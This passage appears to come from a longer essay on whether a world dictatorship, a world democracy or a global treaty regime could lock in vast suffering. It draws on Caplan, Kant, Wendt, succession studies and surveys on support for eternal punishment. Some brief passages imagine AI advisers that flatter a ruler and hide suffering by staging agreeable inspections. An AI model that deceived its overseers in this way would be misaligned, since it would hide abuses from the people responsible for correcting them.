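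That makes succession the weak point. Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan thinks the Soviet Union might have survived if the Politburo had considered only hard-liners in 1985 instead of appointing Gorbachev.

Caplan thinks the heirs of these regimes lost faith mainly because other countries were richer and happier, which senior officials were especially likely to see in person. A regime can try to prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind, and eventually a neighbour may be able to overthrow it at little risk.

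A world state would escape this dilemma, because it could stagnate safely. Caplan adds that stagnation might help it, because officials can apply a rule against all change more easily than a rule against changes that threaten the regime.

He doesn't expect better surveillance to add much, since ordinary police terror already kept the public quiet. The threat to the regime comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He is more worried about brain scans or genetic tests that could screen out these sceptics, and about medicine that could prolong a leader's life.

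Caplan puts the chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within a thousand years, and then lasting a thousand years or more, at 5%. He would lower this to 0.1% if the number of countries never fell, and raise it to 25% if it fell to one. He admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. There are very few cases to learn from, and he treats the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one data point. The 250-fold gap between the two conditional estimates matters more than the exact numbers, because it shows how much of his confidence in recovery depends on other countries existing.

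But a dictator doesn't have to be totalitarian. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have been quite durable, because many of them offer their people a reasonable life and have less to fear if those people compare it with life abroad. A mild dictatorship might therefore be easier to sustain than a terrible one, at least while there are other countries to compare it with.

### What happens when the ruler dies

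Studies of succession support Caplan's view that a change of ruler matters, but not the hope that it usually ends the regime. While 87% of regimes survived a dictator's natural death, *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that only 43% lasted another year after all other kinds of exit, such as coups and civil wars. Part of the reason may be that rulers who die in office tend to be well established. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about their research, reports that they had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for leaders who left in other ways.

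Personalist dictators, who hold power themselves instead of sharing it with a party or junta, are the closest match to this form. Most of them refuse to name an heir, because an heir could become a rival. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that a regime crisis is especially likely when a dictator with great personal power dies. Yet according to an interview in Meduza (2023), about 80% of personalist regimes survive the dictator's death. Both can be true if most of these regimes have a crisis and get through it. The people around the dead ruler want to keep their positions, so they have a strong incentive to agree on a successor who will protect them.

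Democracy seldom follows a long dictatorship. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that in the year after leaders of 20 years or more left power, the same regime continued in 45% of cases, a new autocracy took over in 31%, and democracy followed in 24%. For personalist rulers who were also 65 or older, democracy followed in 8% of cases.

Policy changes more readily than the regime. Repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, most of all after long personalist rule. This may be partly a return to normal, since repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) used leaders' deaths in office as a natural experiment and found that economic growth changed when the leader did. The effect was strongest in autocracies with few constraints on the ruler. Growth isn't a measure of suffering, but a ruler who can change the whole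 economy can probably also change how prisoners are treated.

What follows a dictator's rule also depends on how it ends. Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss* compares successful and failed assassination attempts since 1875 and finds that killing an autocrat led, on average, to lasting moves towards democracy. A world dictator with loyal machine guards would be much harder to kill, so the rule might end only with the dictator's natural death, which tends to bring the least political change.

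### A ruler who doesn't die

Life extension would remove that way out too. Suppose that a new ruler takes over every 30 years, which is roughly how long the older, long-serving dictators in *After Putin* typically lasted, and that each new ruler has a one-in-three chance (an invented number) of ending an existing system of mass suffering. The average wait would be three reigns, or 90 years, which is a correction rate of about 1.1% a year. If reigns lasted 1,000 years, the average wait would be 3,000 years.

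A long-lived ruler also delays the arrival of a cruel heir. If change came only through succession, longer reigns would lower the failure rate and the correction rate in the same proportion, so the long-run share of time in the bad state would stay the same. But the outcome would depend much more on who ruled first, and entirely on that if the ruler never died.

A digital copy of the ruler would be more secure than a healthy body, and the ruler could fill senior posts with copies who shared the same aims. But copies that lived different lives might come to disagree, and each would have some claim to be the rightful ruler. Regular resets, which Finnveden and colleagues suggest for AIs, would prevent such disagreements, but a ruler who is always reset can never learn enough to regret anything. A living ruler who feared becoming more lenient might also give a copy a veto, and the old copy could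 then overrule the ruler if they did mellow.

Caplan thinks life extension poses a real but small risk of eternal tyranny, and that it would be madness to make everyone die of old age to avoid it. That seems right about medicine in general, but an office can have a fixed term even if the person holding it never ages.

### Flattery and bad information

A dictator who wanted to prevent suffering would first have to find out about it. Caplan argues that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, because a warning sounds like dissent, and therefore like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that long-serving personalist rulers surround themselves with "yes men", lose touch with the public and become prone to mistakes.

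This problem would probably be worse for a world ruler. A national dictator learns some unwelcome facts from foreign newspapers, lost wars and falling exports, even if officials hide them. Under a singleton there are no other countries, so the ruler would lack these sources. If officials reported that the digital workers were content, the ruler might never see evidence to the contrary.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* extends the worry from facts to values. Someone who seized power alone might have only dependants and sycophantic AIs to talk to, none of whom would argue hard against the ruler's beliefs. The essay's guess is that most of the benefit of having equals who disagree comes from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, provided they talk to each other. Even if those numbers are wrong, the first few people who can safely contradict a ruler probably do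 matter more than the next thousand.

Well-designed AI advisers could tell a ruler things that no courtier would dare to, since they have no families or careers to protect, and they could inspect every farm and data centre. But a ruler who gets rid of frank ministers will probably get rid of frank machines too. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that flattery by existing AI tools has already contributed to delusions in some users. It also describes a hypothetical case in which a superintelligent flatterer builds the hell that a religious ruler expects to exist. That case is very speculative, but an AI could hide an enormous amount of suffering just by arranging agreeable inspection visits.

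### A change of heart

A dictator who does learn of an abuse can stop it immediately, without a debate in parliament or a court challenge from industry. Caplan concedes that totalitarian methods are very effective once the ruler makes something a priority, and cites how quickly Stalin built nuclear weapons. A ruler who cared as much about ending factory farming could presumably do that quickly too.

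*When states go bad* (Bellamy, 2015) surveyed mass killings by states since 1945 and found that around half ended only when the perpetrators decided to stop. Bellamy calls it a misconception that foreign armed intervention is one of the main ways such killings end. If he is right, the absence of outside powers that could invade a singleton matters less than the fall of the Nazis would suggest.

But perpetrators can decide to stop without having a change of heart. Conley and Hazlett (2021), in *How very massive atrocities end*, assembled data on all 43 atrocities since 1945 that killed at least 50,000 civilians, and Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies* sorts the endings of such atrocities into types. In some cases the perpetrators had achieved what they wanted. In others they stayed in power but switched to different methods, for instance because the killing was doing them too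 much military, political or economic damage. A ruler without rivals or unreliable soldiers would face little such damage. And if the ruler's aim were to make enemies suffer forever, it would never be fully achieved.

The best-known cases of relief, under Khrushchev and Deng, came from new rulers rather than from old ones who repented. Relief that depends on one person's will is worth having, but that person or a successor can easily withdraw it. In the Soviet Union, repression eased under Khrushchev, returned under Brezhnev and eased again under Gorbachev.

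### Cruelty, indifference and neglect

There are three rather different ways for a dictator to bring about vast suffering, and they call for different remedies.

A dictator might want others to suffer. According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, the most dangerous people are those with malevolent traits, such as sadism, and ideological fanatics. Sadists may enjoy others' pain, while fanatics may believe that wrongdoers, including everyone who disagrees with them, morally ought to suffer. Some would keep these values however long they reflected, and better information wouldn't help much, because fanatical ideologies treat doubt itself as evil and some malevolent people see empathy as weakness.

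People like this are a minority, but rulers aren't a random sample of humanity. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics are more willing to attempt violent takeovers and may be better at them. It also finds that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strongly malevolent traits. Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their violent views years before they took power, so a candidate's past writings are worth taking literally.

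An indifferent ruler knows about the suffering but doesn't care enough to give anything up. Such a ruler might run an economy on miserable digital workers because they were slightly cheaper. *Two sources of human misalignment* gives more reason for hope about selfish people than about cruel ones, because altruists could trade with the selfish. For example, selfish people could accept some of the altruists' resources in return for using somewhat less efficient methods that involve much less suffering. Under a dictator, however, altruists own only what the ruler lets them keep, so they may have nothing to offer.

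The essay also expresses hope that technology will make kindness easier, since most people care at least a little about animals. One commenter replied that technology had produced factory farming, and that the most effective way to control AIs might involve treating them terribly. I don't think either view is obviously right. The effect probably depends on the technology, and a world ruler would have a lot of influence over which technologies people develop.

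A dictator could neglect suffering without any bad motive. He may never have wondered whether some kinds of software can suffer, or what happens to wild animals when settlers take them to another planet. In a world with many powerholders, one of them might take up such a cause. Forethought calls these people "champions" for rare values, and estimates that adding powerholders keeps helping in this way up to about 10,000. People without power could make the same arguments to a dictator, but they might be afraid to press them, or he might not take them seriously.

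Deliberate cruelty would probably be the worst of the three for each victim. Neglect seems by far the most likely, because it happens if the ruler does nothing. It is also the easiest to fix, if somebody can get the ruler's attention.

### Why a dictator might do little harm

Many people have wants that are easy to satisfy, and Forethought calls them "easygoers". They might want the Milky Way to be pleasant for humans but care little about distant galaxies. In Forethought's model, they greatly outnumber people with strong preferences about how to use all the resources of space. An easygoing dictator might want safety, comfort and admiration, and leave most of the universe empty. Empty galaxies contain no suffering, which counts strongly in such a ruler's favour for anyone who cares mainly about preventing the worst outcomes.

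A secure dictator might also have no need for terror. Totalitarian states used violence largely to change people's behaviour, and Caplan suggests that drugs or genetic engineering could one day make a population docile enough to govern without brutality. Such a world would be grim in other ways, but it might not contain much suffering.

Having one ruler instead of many also lowers the chance that a torturer holds power. Suppose that one person in a hundred would torture others if given absolute power. A single ruler picked at random would have a 1% chance of being a torturer. If we picked a hundred rulers at random and gave each an equal share of the world, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them was a torturer. The expected share of the world under a torturer is 1% either way, but somebody who thought that even 1% of the universe would be enough for astronomical suffering might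 prefer the single ruler.

This argument assumes that the hundred rulers leave each other alone. If the other 99 could forbid torture everywhere, having many rulers would be far safer than having a lone dictator, whom nobody could stop. The argument also assumes that rulers are chosen at random, but ambitious and ruthless people are more likely to win a struggle for supreme power. I also worry that easygoers may not stay easygoing, since Forethought allows that people may develop more resource-hungry preferences once they have satisfied the modest ones. A ruler who doesn't care about distant galaxies might also let subordinates or machines settle them without asking what life there was like.

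A modest and kind dictator could well turn out better than a badly run democracy, but nobody can reliably pick one in advance or remove one who changes for the worse.

### Warning signs

Many ordinary autocracies show some of these signs, so no single sign proves that a dangerous singleton is emerging. The signs matter most in a government that already has almost no rivals.

- **Military or police AI answers to a person.** The chain of command should refuse unlawful orders, and outsiders should be able to test that it does. It is a bad sign if one company or office supplies both the AI and the only tools for checking it.
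- **The government stops needing its people.** This could show up as revenue that comes almost entirely from automated industry, or as machines replacing the particular units that once refused to fire on crowds.
- **A leader escapes a term limit.** Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research that about a third of leaders who reached the end of their final term between 1975 and 2018 tried to get round the limit, and about half of those failed. But of 13 authoritarian leaders who succeeded between 1992 and 2009, 12 stayed for at least another decade or died in office.
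- **Bad news stops reaching the top.** Look for advisers who all depend on the ruler, and for what happened to the last official who reported a serious mistake. An AI adviser that never disagrees is the same problem in a new form.
- **The ruler talks about enemies who deserve to suffer.** Punishment that goes well beyond deterrence is especially worrying, as is a growing list of people who supposedly deserve it.
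- **The ruler plans never to leave.** Private research into life extension or brain emulation could have innocent motives. It is much harder to excuse alongside a refusal to allow any successor, or a plan to give a stored copy permanent authority.

The first two signs are the most urgent because they show that soldiers, officials and taxpayers are losing the ability to refuse. While people can still refuse, they may be able to act on the other signs.

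## A democratic world government

In a democratic world government, the world's voters, acting through their representatives, could replace their rulers at scheduled elections without waiting for a coup or a ruler's death. This would give them far more control over their rulers than a dictator's subjects have. It is less clear how well such a government would protect beings who aren't voters, and in a very large future, those beings could experience most of the suffering.

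### The case for a world state

In *Global democracy* (2008), the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that separate nation states can't solve the problems of war, global injustice and the environment. He thinks milder remedies, such as cooperation between sovereign states, are ineffective, and that a world government would be desirable in its own right. Luis Cabrera's *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004) argues that meeting the claims of the world's poor requires institutions with authority over states.

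Tännsjö's later *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (2019) says that some existential problems can't be solved without a world government, and that it is desirable for an elected world body to hold that government responsible. If the government is necessary but the elected body is only desirable, frightened people might accept the government without the elected body.

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) predicts that a world state will emerge, and guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years. He defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and argues that two pressures push the world towards having only one. First, states that can't trust each other keep arming, so their weapons become more destructive and staying separate becomes more dangerous. Second, people and groups want others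 to recognise them as equals. Recognition that a stronger party can withdraw doesn't satisfy them for long, so they press for recognition that somebody can enforce.

As evidence, Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. But decolonisation reversed this trend for much of the last century, and one planet's history can't show that an outcome is inevitable. Wendt's account of what a world state would need is more useful. States would have to stop seeing each other as military threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept binding decisions about the use of force.

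### Kant's objection

Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), wanted a league of free states that would keep the peace without ruling its members. He argued in the essay's *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* that "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent." If one power absorbed all the others, it would become a "soulless despotism" that stifled the seeds of good and then fell into anarchy. Kant preferred a peace that rested on a balance between competing states.

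Kant defined a government as despotic if it carries out laws that it has itself decreed, and as republican if its legislature and executive are separate. A world parliament with a separate executive could be republican by this definition, so his objection to world government is mainly to its size.

Wendt replies that technology now allows a government to enforce its laws anywhere on the planet. That seems right for Earth, but distance would matter again if people settled other stars. A message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so a court that ordered a colony to stop an abuse would wait over eight years to learn whether the colony had obeyed.

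Wendt also argues that a despotic world state wouldn't last, because people it refused to recognise as equals would keep trying to break away. That argument is reassuring only if they have some chance of succeeding. Wendt's world state could prevent secession by force, and machines that obeyed its orders would make that much easier. He is more persuasive when he compares a world democracy with the present, when a powerful state can kill foreigners without answering to them. Under a world democracy, those foreigners would be voters.

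Kant's fears included the final collapse into anarchy. For anyone worried about permanent suffering, a despotism that collapses is better than one that doesn't, though many people would suffer in the collapse. Advanced AI could make either lasting despotism or collapse more likely. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that it could give governments unprecedented powers of surveillance and control, or empower private groups so much that governments lose their authority.

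### Federalism and subsidiarity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern supporters of world government generally favour gradual changes to global institutions that lead towards federalism, and don't want to abolish the system of states outright. Few want one capital to run everything. Under subsidiarity, each decision belongs to the lowest level of government that can handle it. Wendt thinks a world state could leave culture, economic policy and local politics to its members. It could also rely on national armies, as long as a common body could command them against a threat. A completed European Union that covered the whole globe would qualify as a world state.

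In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), Ilya Somin, a law professor who favours open borders, doubts that such limits would hold. He points out that central power has grown greatly in the United States, Canada and Australia, and that constitutional limits often give way in a crisis.

Too much local power could create as great a risk of suffering as too little. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that broad local sovereignty could give fanatics unchecked power inside their own territory. It considers pooled decisions safer, though still vulnerable. A federation could therefore let its provinces differ on taxes, schools and religion but forbid them all to torture.

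### How long constitutional rights last

Supporters also answer Kant by pointing to constitutional rights, but most constitutions don't last long. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), studied constitutions since 1789 and found a typical lifespan of about 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were fairly easy to amend and more of society had taken part in making them. Wars and foreign occupations ended some constitutions. A world constitution wouldn't face those dangers, so it and any mistakes in it might outlast any national constitution.

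The rules for amendment determine how hard those mistakes are to correct. In the United States, an amendment normally needs approval from two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, and only 27 have succeeded. If a world federation copied the three-quarters rule and gave each of today's roughly 200 countries one vote, any 51 countries could block an amendment. The 51 least populous contain less than 1% of humanity. They could block an attempt to legalise torture, but also an attempt to end a cruelty that the founders had overlooked.

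The American founders protected a moral wrong in their constitution, which stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited any earlier amendment to that clause. Slavery ended only after a civil war. Germany's constitution limits amendments more carefully. It forbids those that would affect human dignity or a few basic principles of government, and lets later generations change most of the rest.

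### How a world democracy would find its mistakes

Voters can punish a government for its mistakes, but they may not know about them. Somin argues that most people have little reason to study politics, because one vote almost never decides an election. Voters who struggle to follow one country's policies would find the whole world's even harder to follow. Voters also judge their government partly by comparing it with others, and a world government would have no counterpart to compare it with.

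Courts can help someone who has no public support, since a single complaint is enough to start a case. They depend less on foreign countries than elections do, but a world state would still lose the check that foreign courts provide. In 1998, British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London at the request of a Spanish judge. No judge outside a world state could request the arrest of its former leaders.

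The press would lose more under a world government, because there would be no foreign publishers and a reporter who exposed a state secret would have no country to flee to. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, a history of the Soviet prison camps, first appeared in Paris because no publisher in the Soviet Union could print it openly.

Provinces within a federal world state could replace part of what was lost. Switzerland had eliminated battery cages for hens by 1992, and the European Union banned the barest kind 20 years later. A province could set a similar example, and its newspapers could publish what others wouldn't. Somin concedes that a world state might make it easier to move between regions, though he notes that many governments restrict movement within their own borders. Moving also wouldn't help people escape a mistake in world law, which would affect every province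 at once.

People could also compare the world state with the past. Wendt suggests that it might define itself against the age of warring states, much as modern Germany defines itself against the Nazis. That could help keep the peace, but almost any government would seem good compared with a world war. People could not judge the treatment of digital minds this way, because there is no earlier treatment to compare it with.

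### Factory farming as a test

All these protections depend on someone who can vote, sue, publish or leave, and animals can't do any of these things. Kant argued that citizens of a republic are careful about starting a war because they would have to fight and pay for it, while a king who gives up none of "the pleasures of his table" can start one for trivial reasons. Voters have roughly the same relation to farmed animals as that king had to his soldiers, because the animals suffer the consequences of what voters decide.

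Wendt's theory has a similar limit. Great powers eventually recognise weaker peoples partly because those peoples acquire weapons and become dangerous to ignore. Hens will never pose such a threat, so a world state could satisfy every human demand for recognition and still keep hens in cages.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts the number of animals killed by factory farming at hundreds of billions a year. The figure for land animals alone is about 70 billion, and fish probably account for most of the difference. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019.

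Democracy did not cause factory farming. China is not a democracy, and it is the largest producer of both pigs and farmed fish. But free elections, courts and newspapers have not ended the practice so far. Secrecy is only a small part of the reason, since journalists and campaigners have published footage from inside farms for decades.

Voters sometimes help animals. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved a law that required more space for hens, pigs and calves, and banned the sale of eggs and meat from farms elsewhere that didn't provide it. In 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to phase out factory farming. Two votes are weak evidence, but they fit the view that most people will pay a little, though not a lot, to reduce cruelty.

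This record casts doubt on the 2% annual correction rate used for an open order in the model of failure and recovery. At that rate, about 70% of democracies would have abolished factory farming within 60 years, but none has. A rate of 2% might be reasonable for abuses whose victims can vote. If the rate were 0.2% for abuses whose victims can't vote, and the failure rate stayed at 0.1%, the order would spend a third of its time in the bad state in the long run, instead of about 5%.

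### Who could speak for them

A guardian is a person or office with a legal duty to act for those who can't act for themselves. Courts already appoint guardians for children. The Swiss canton of Zurich used to employ a lawyer to represent animals in cruelty cases. In 2010 the Swiss voted on whether every canton should have one, and about 70% said no. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, with the right to comment on bills, and let it lapse after one five-year term. Guardians are most useful when they obstruct the majority, but as both cases show, the majority can usually get rid of them.

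Representatives with reserved seats in parliament would be harder to ignore than a lawyer. New Zealand has had seats for Māori since 1867, and Māori voters fill them, but animals can't vote, so somebody else would have to fill theirs. If the general public did so, the farming industry could pay for candidates of its own. If animal welfare groups did, people would fight over which groups counted. A few representatives also can't outvote the rest of parliament, although their votes can be valuable when it is closely divided.

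Some digital minds might be able to vote, but whoever owned the hardware could make a million copies of one obedient voter before an election. Giving each mind one vote would hand power to the people who could afford the most copies. Giving digital minds a fixed share of seats would prevent this, but their owners might still choose which minds to create and what those minds wanted. Having an independent guardian represent them seems safer, at least until someone can tell which digital minds can suffer and whether they are free to say so.

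Future beings also can't vote or complain, and they may outnumber everyone alive. Guardians representing them would be most useful before irreversible decisions, such as sending settlers to another star.

### How many people want eternal punishment

Indifference is probably the more common danger in a democracy, but some voters want certain people to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The analysis covers the 1,084 who passed checks for attention, honesty, age and basic consistency.

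One statement was that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever." The main result counted only respondents who agreed with this, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of all people (more than 80 million) deserve such pain forever.

Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The shares were similar or slightly lower when the first statement was instead that the world should have a system for making deserving people suffer forever, or that the respondent would create such a system.

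The exact figures may be unreliable, because the respondents were online volunteers who didn't represent their countries, and some may have clicked through without much thought. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed the checks. Among those who did, 51% agreed that hell should be created, but only about half of these also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar results, though with somewhat less support for punishment.

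The three conditions make the estimate cautious, but voters in a referendum usually answer only one question. If we count only agreement with the statement about creating hell, the share is 18% to 20% in the United Kingdom and the United States, and 51% to 57% in the other four countries. A terrible policy might get far more support on a badly worded ballot than people would give it after a few more questions.

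### What a punitive minority could get

If every decision needed a simple majority, 15% of voters would get nothing on their own, but they could do much better by bargaining. Suppose a world parliament has 100 seats, and three parties hold 45, 40 and 15 of them. Any two parties have a majority, so the smallest is as useful to a coalition as either of the others. If it cares most about harsh punishment and its partner cares mainly about taxes, the partner might let it run the prisons, and prisoners would have few votes to oppose this.

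Compromise offers little protection when one party demands eternal torture. If the smallest party demanded it for 80 million people and settled for 80,000, those 80,000 would still suffer forever. The two larger parties could prevent this by agreeing never to bargain over torture, but each would be tempted to break the agreement whenever it needed the smallest party's 15 seats.

Entrenched rights would take the subject out of coalition talks. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that the most important rule in any constitution for the far future may be a ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. If the constitution includes this ban from the beginning and repeal needs a three-quarters majority, a punitive minority can't remove it. But if people try to add the ban later under the same rule, a minority of just over a quarter can block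 it.

A minority of 15% is also more dangerous if its members live together. They would lose every local election if they were spread evenly around the world, but if they gathered in one province, they might be a majority there, with their own courts and prisons.

Survey answers like these are a doubtful guide to policy. Pew Research Center found that 58% of Americans thought torturing suspected terrorists could be justified, and the median across the countries it surveyed was 40%. Yet in 2015 the US Congress passed a law restricting interrogators to methods in the army's field manual. The Central Intelligence Agency had tortured prisoners after the attacks of September 2001, but in secret and without asking voters.

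Carrying out a cruel wish currently requires the cooperation of legislators, lawyers and prison guards, many of whom would refuse. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that with powerful enough AI, carrying out a preference could become as quick and abstract as answering a survey. Survey answers would then matter more than they do now.

### Design choices and signs of failure

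The most valuable choice a democratic world government could make is probably to ban extreme suffering at its founding, with a ban that binds every province and can't be suspended in an emergency. The ban should cover suffering that is a by-product of business as well as deliberate cruelty, since a ban on cruelty alone might not apply to factory farms. An early sign of failure would be a law, passed without a serious inquiry, declaring that some profitable class of beings can't suffer.

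The ban needs guardians with the power to inspect, sue and suspend. Abolishing them or their budget should be as hard as abolishing the ban. If parliament cuts their funding after an unwelcome ruling, they have probably lost their independence.

Laws should be fairly easy to change, except for the ban, the right to vote and the procedure for amendments. It is a bad sign if a few small provinces keep blocking a reform that wins large majorities.

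Provinces can expose one another's mistakes only if they really differ. If they all buy the same AI adviser and copy the same model laws, a journalist or a court in one is unlikely to notice what the others have missed.

The first years may need the most care. *Singleton* suggests, from an informal reading of history, that regimes are especially likely to get worse just after a violent or dramatic change, and are unlikely to get much worse after the first few generations of leaders. Somin, who is less optimistic, imagines a constant 1% yearly risk of dictatorship, which comes to about 63% over a century (his own figure of 37% is the chance of escaping it). A gradual union of existing democracies therefore looks safer than a world state created during a war or a panic. If a world state does form in an emergency, the powers it takes should expire on a fixed date, and a second extension would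 be a reason for alarm.

Settlement of other stars should wait until guardians can travel with the settlers and stop abuses without first seeking approval from Earth.

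## A global treaty regime

In a global treaty regime, each country keeps its own government and most of its own laws, but every government must obey common rules on a few subjects. Many people would find this easier to accept than a world parliament, since governments already sign treaties regularly. No existing treaty is a singleton, though, and turning one into a singleton would remove some of the ways governments can now escape or correct a bad treaty.

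### How far existing treaties fall short

On paper, the United Nations Charter of 1945 comes fairly close to creating the supreme agency that Bostrom's definition requires. Members agree to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, which can cut off a country's trade and communications or use force against it. But any decision not about procedure needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and the agreement of all five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Council therefore can't act against a permanent member or anyone a permanent member wants to protect. It also has no army. The founders expected members to promise it troops through special agreements, but no country has ever signed one.

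The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) has better inspection. Members without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. However, any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

North Korea showed how little the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can restrain a determined member. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, it refused a special inspection in 1993, announced its withdrawal, and then suspended it. Only one day of its notice period remained. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that it had to give only one more day's notice, as the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, recorded at the time. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council, where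 China and Russia blocked even a statement. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons, despite years of sanctions. Finke notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that many governments don't recognise the withdrawal as lawful.

Deleting the exit clause wouldn't solve this. The UN Charter has no exit clause, and under international law a country generally can't leave such a treaty unless the other parties consent or clearly meant to allow it. Yet Indonesia announced in 1965 that it was leaving the UN. Nobody stopped it, and it came back the following year.

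### The Baruch Plan

The most serious attempt to close these gaps came in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech by the American representative Bernard Baruch to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, beginning with raw uranium, and license the rest. Its inspectors would have free access. Their job would be fairly simple, because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so finding anyone else's would prove a violation.

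Baruch wanted countries that broke the rules to face swift and certain punishment and to have no veto. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out that automatic punishment went much further than the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had recommended in the report behind the plan.

The two sides disagreed about who should give up power first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working. Walter Bedell Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, reported that month that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones. The Soviet government later offered to introduce the ban and the controls at the same time, but the two sides still did not reach an agreement. An agreement may never have been possible, because Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily believe that one was possible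 or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

Any treaty singleton would face the same difficulty of getting its strongest members to give up their ability to resist it before they had seen it work.

| | UN Charter | NPT | Baruch Plan | Treaty singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a member leave? | No clause allows it, but nobody prevents it | Yes, on three months' notice | Baruch mentioned no right to leave | No, in law or in practice |
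| What can inspectors see? | The Council may investigate disputes that endanger peace | Nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons | All atomic activities | Everything the rules cover, without the host's consent |
| Who can block enforcement? | Any permanent member | Any permanent member, once a case reaches the Council | No violator | Nobody |

Even Baruch's Authority might not have been strong enough to form a singleton. Its plants would have been on members' territory, and he estimated that a country that seized one could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles around the world, but he didn't propose an army that could take back a seized plant. Abolishing the veto stops a member from blocking enforcement by vote, but a singleton would also need forces that no member could withhold or defeat.

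If the members of a treaty regime, acting together, could extend its rules to any subject and enforce them, they would be the top agency even if the regime regulated very little.

### Proposals for international control of AI

None of the main proposals of 2025 and 2026 for international control of advanced AI would create a singleton. Britain hopes to agree the Manchester Compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails", including checks by independent experts and human ability to step in when an AI goes wrong, but gives no treaty text or penalties. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting the international agreement ahead of a British AI law. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety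 group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but it has no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China has signed. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), a council led by the United States and China would ban the largest AI training runs, inspect computer chips, and use sanctions or more forceful disruption against anyone building superintelligence. But members could leave on 12 months' notice under certain conditions, neither leading power could compel the other, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't yet exist. Finke's proposal is looser still, with a five-year term and four months' notice to leave.

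### Accountability at one remove

Citizens in a treaty regime can hold their own government to account, and the governments can hold the common body to account. A Brazilian who thinks the inspectors are ignoring torture has to get Brazil's government to change its policy, and that government then has to persuade others. People who live under a dictatorship have no say, although their ruler votes in their name. Animals and digital minds have no government to represent them.

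Voting by country can also give very few people a lot of power. Suppose there are 200 countries of equal size with one vote each. If a decision needs a simple majority, 101 governments can pass it. If each of them won office with just over half of its country's votes, about a quarter of the world's voters elected the governments that passed the decision. If a decision needs unanimity, one government can block it, and that government may have been elected by only about a quarter of 1% of the world's voters.

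The Security Council has to give some account of itself in a yearly report to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The Assembly also elects ten of the Council's fifteen members for two-year terms. But those ten can't be re-elected immediately, so the Assembly can't reward a good record with a consecutive term, and the five permanent members never face election.

Governments have one crude way to punish a common body, which is to leave it or threaten to. Finke recommends an exit clause for an AI treaty mainly because a country outside might catch up with the signatories, and would omit the clause if there were no such country. A singleton has no such outsiders, so this argument doesn't apply to it. But governments that can't leave need some other way to discipline the inspectors. Letting a majority of members dismiss the head of the inspectorate would be a start, provided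 the inspectorate's forces would obey the dismissal.

### Why unanimity protects mistakes

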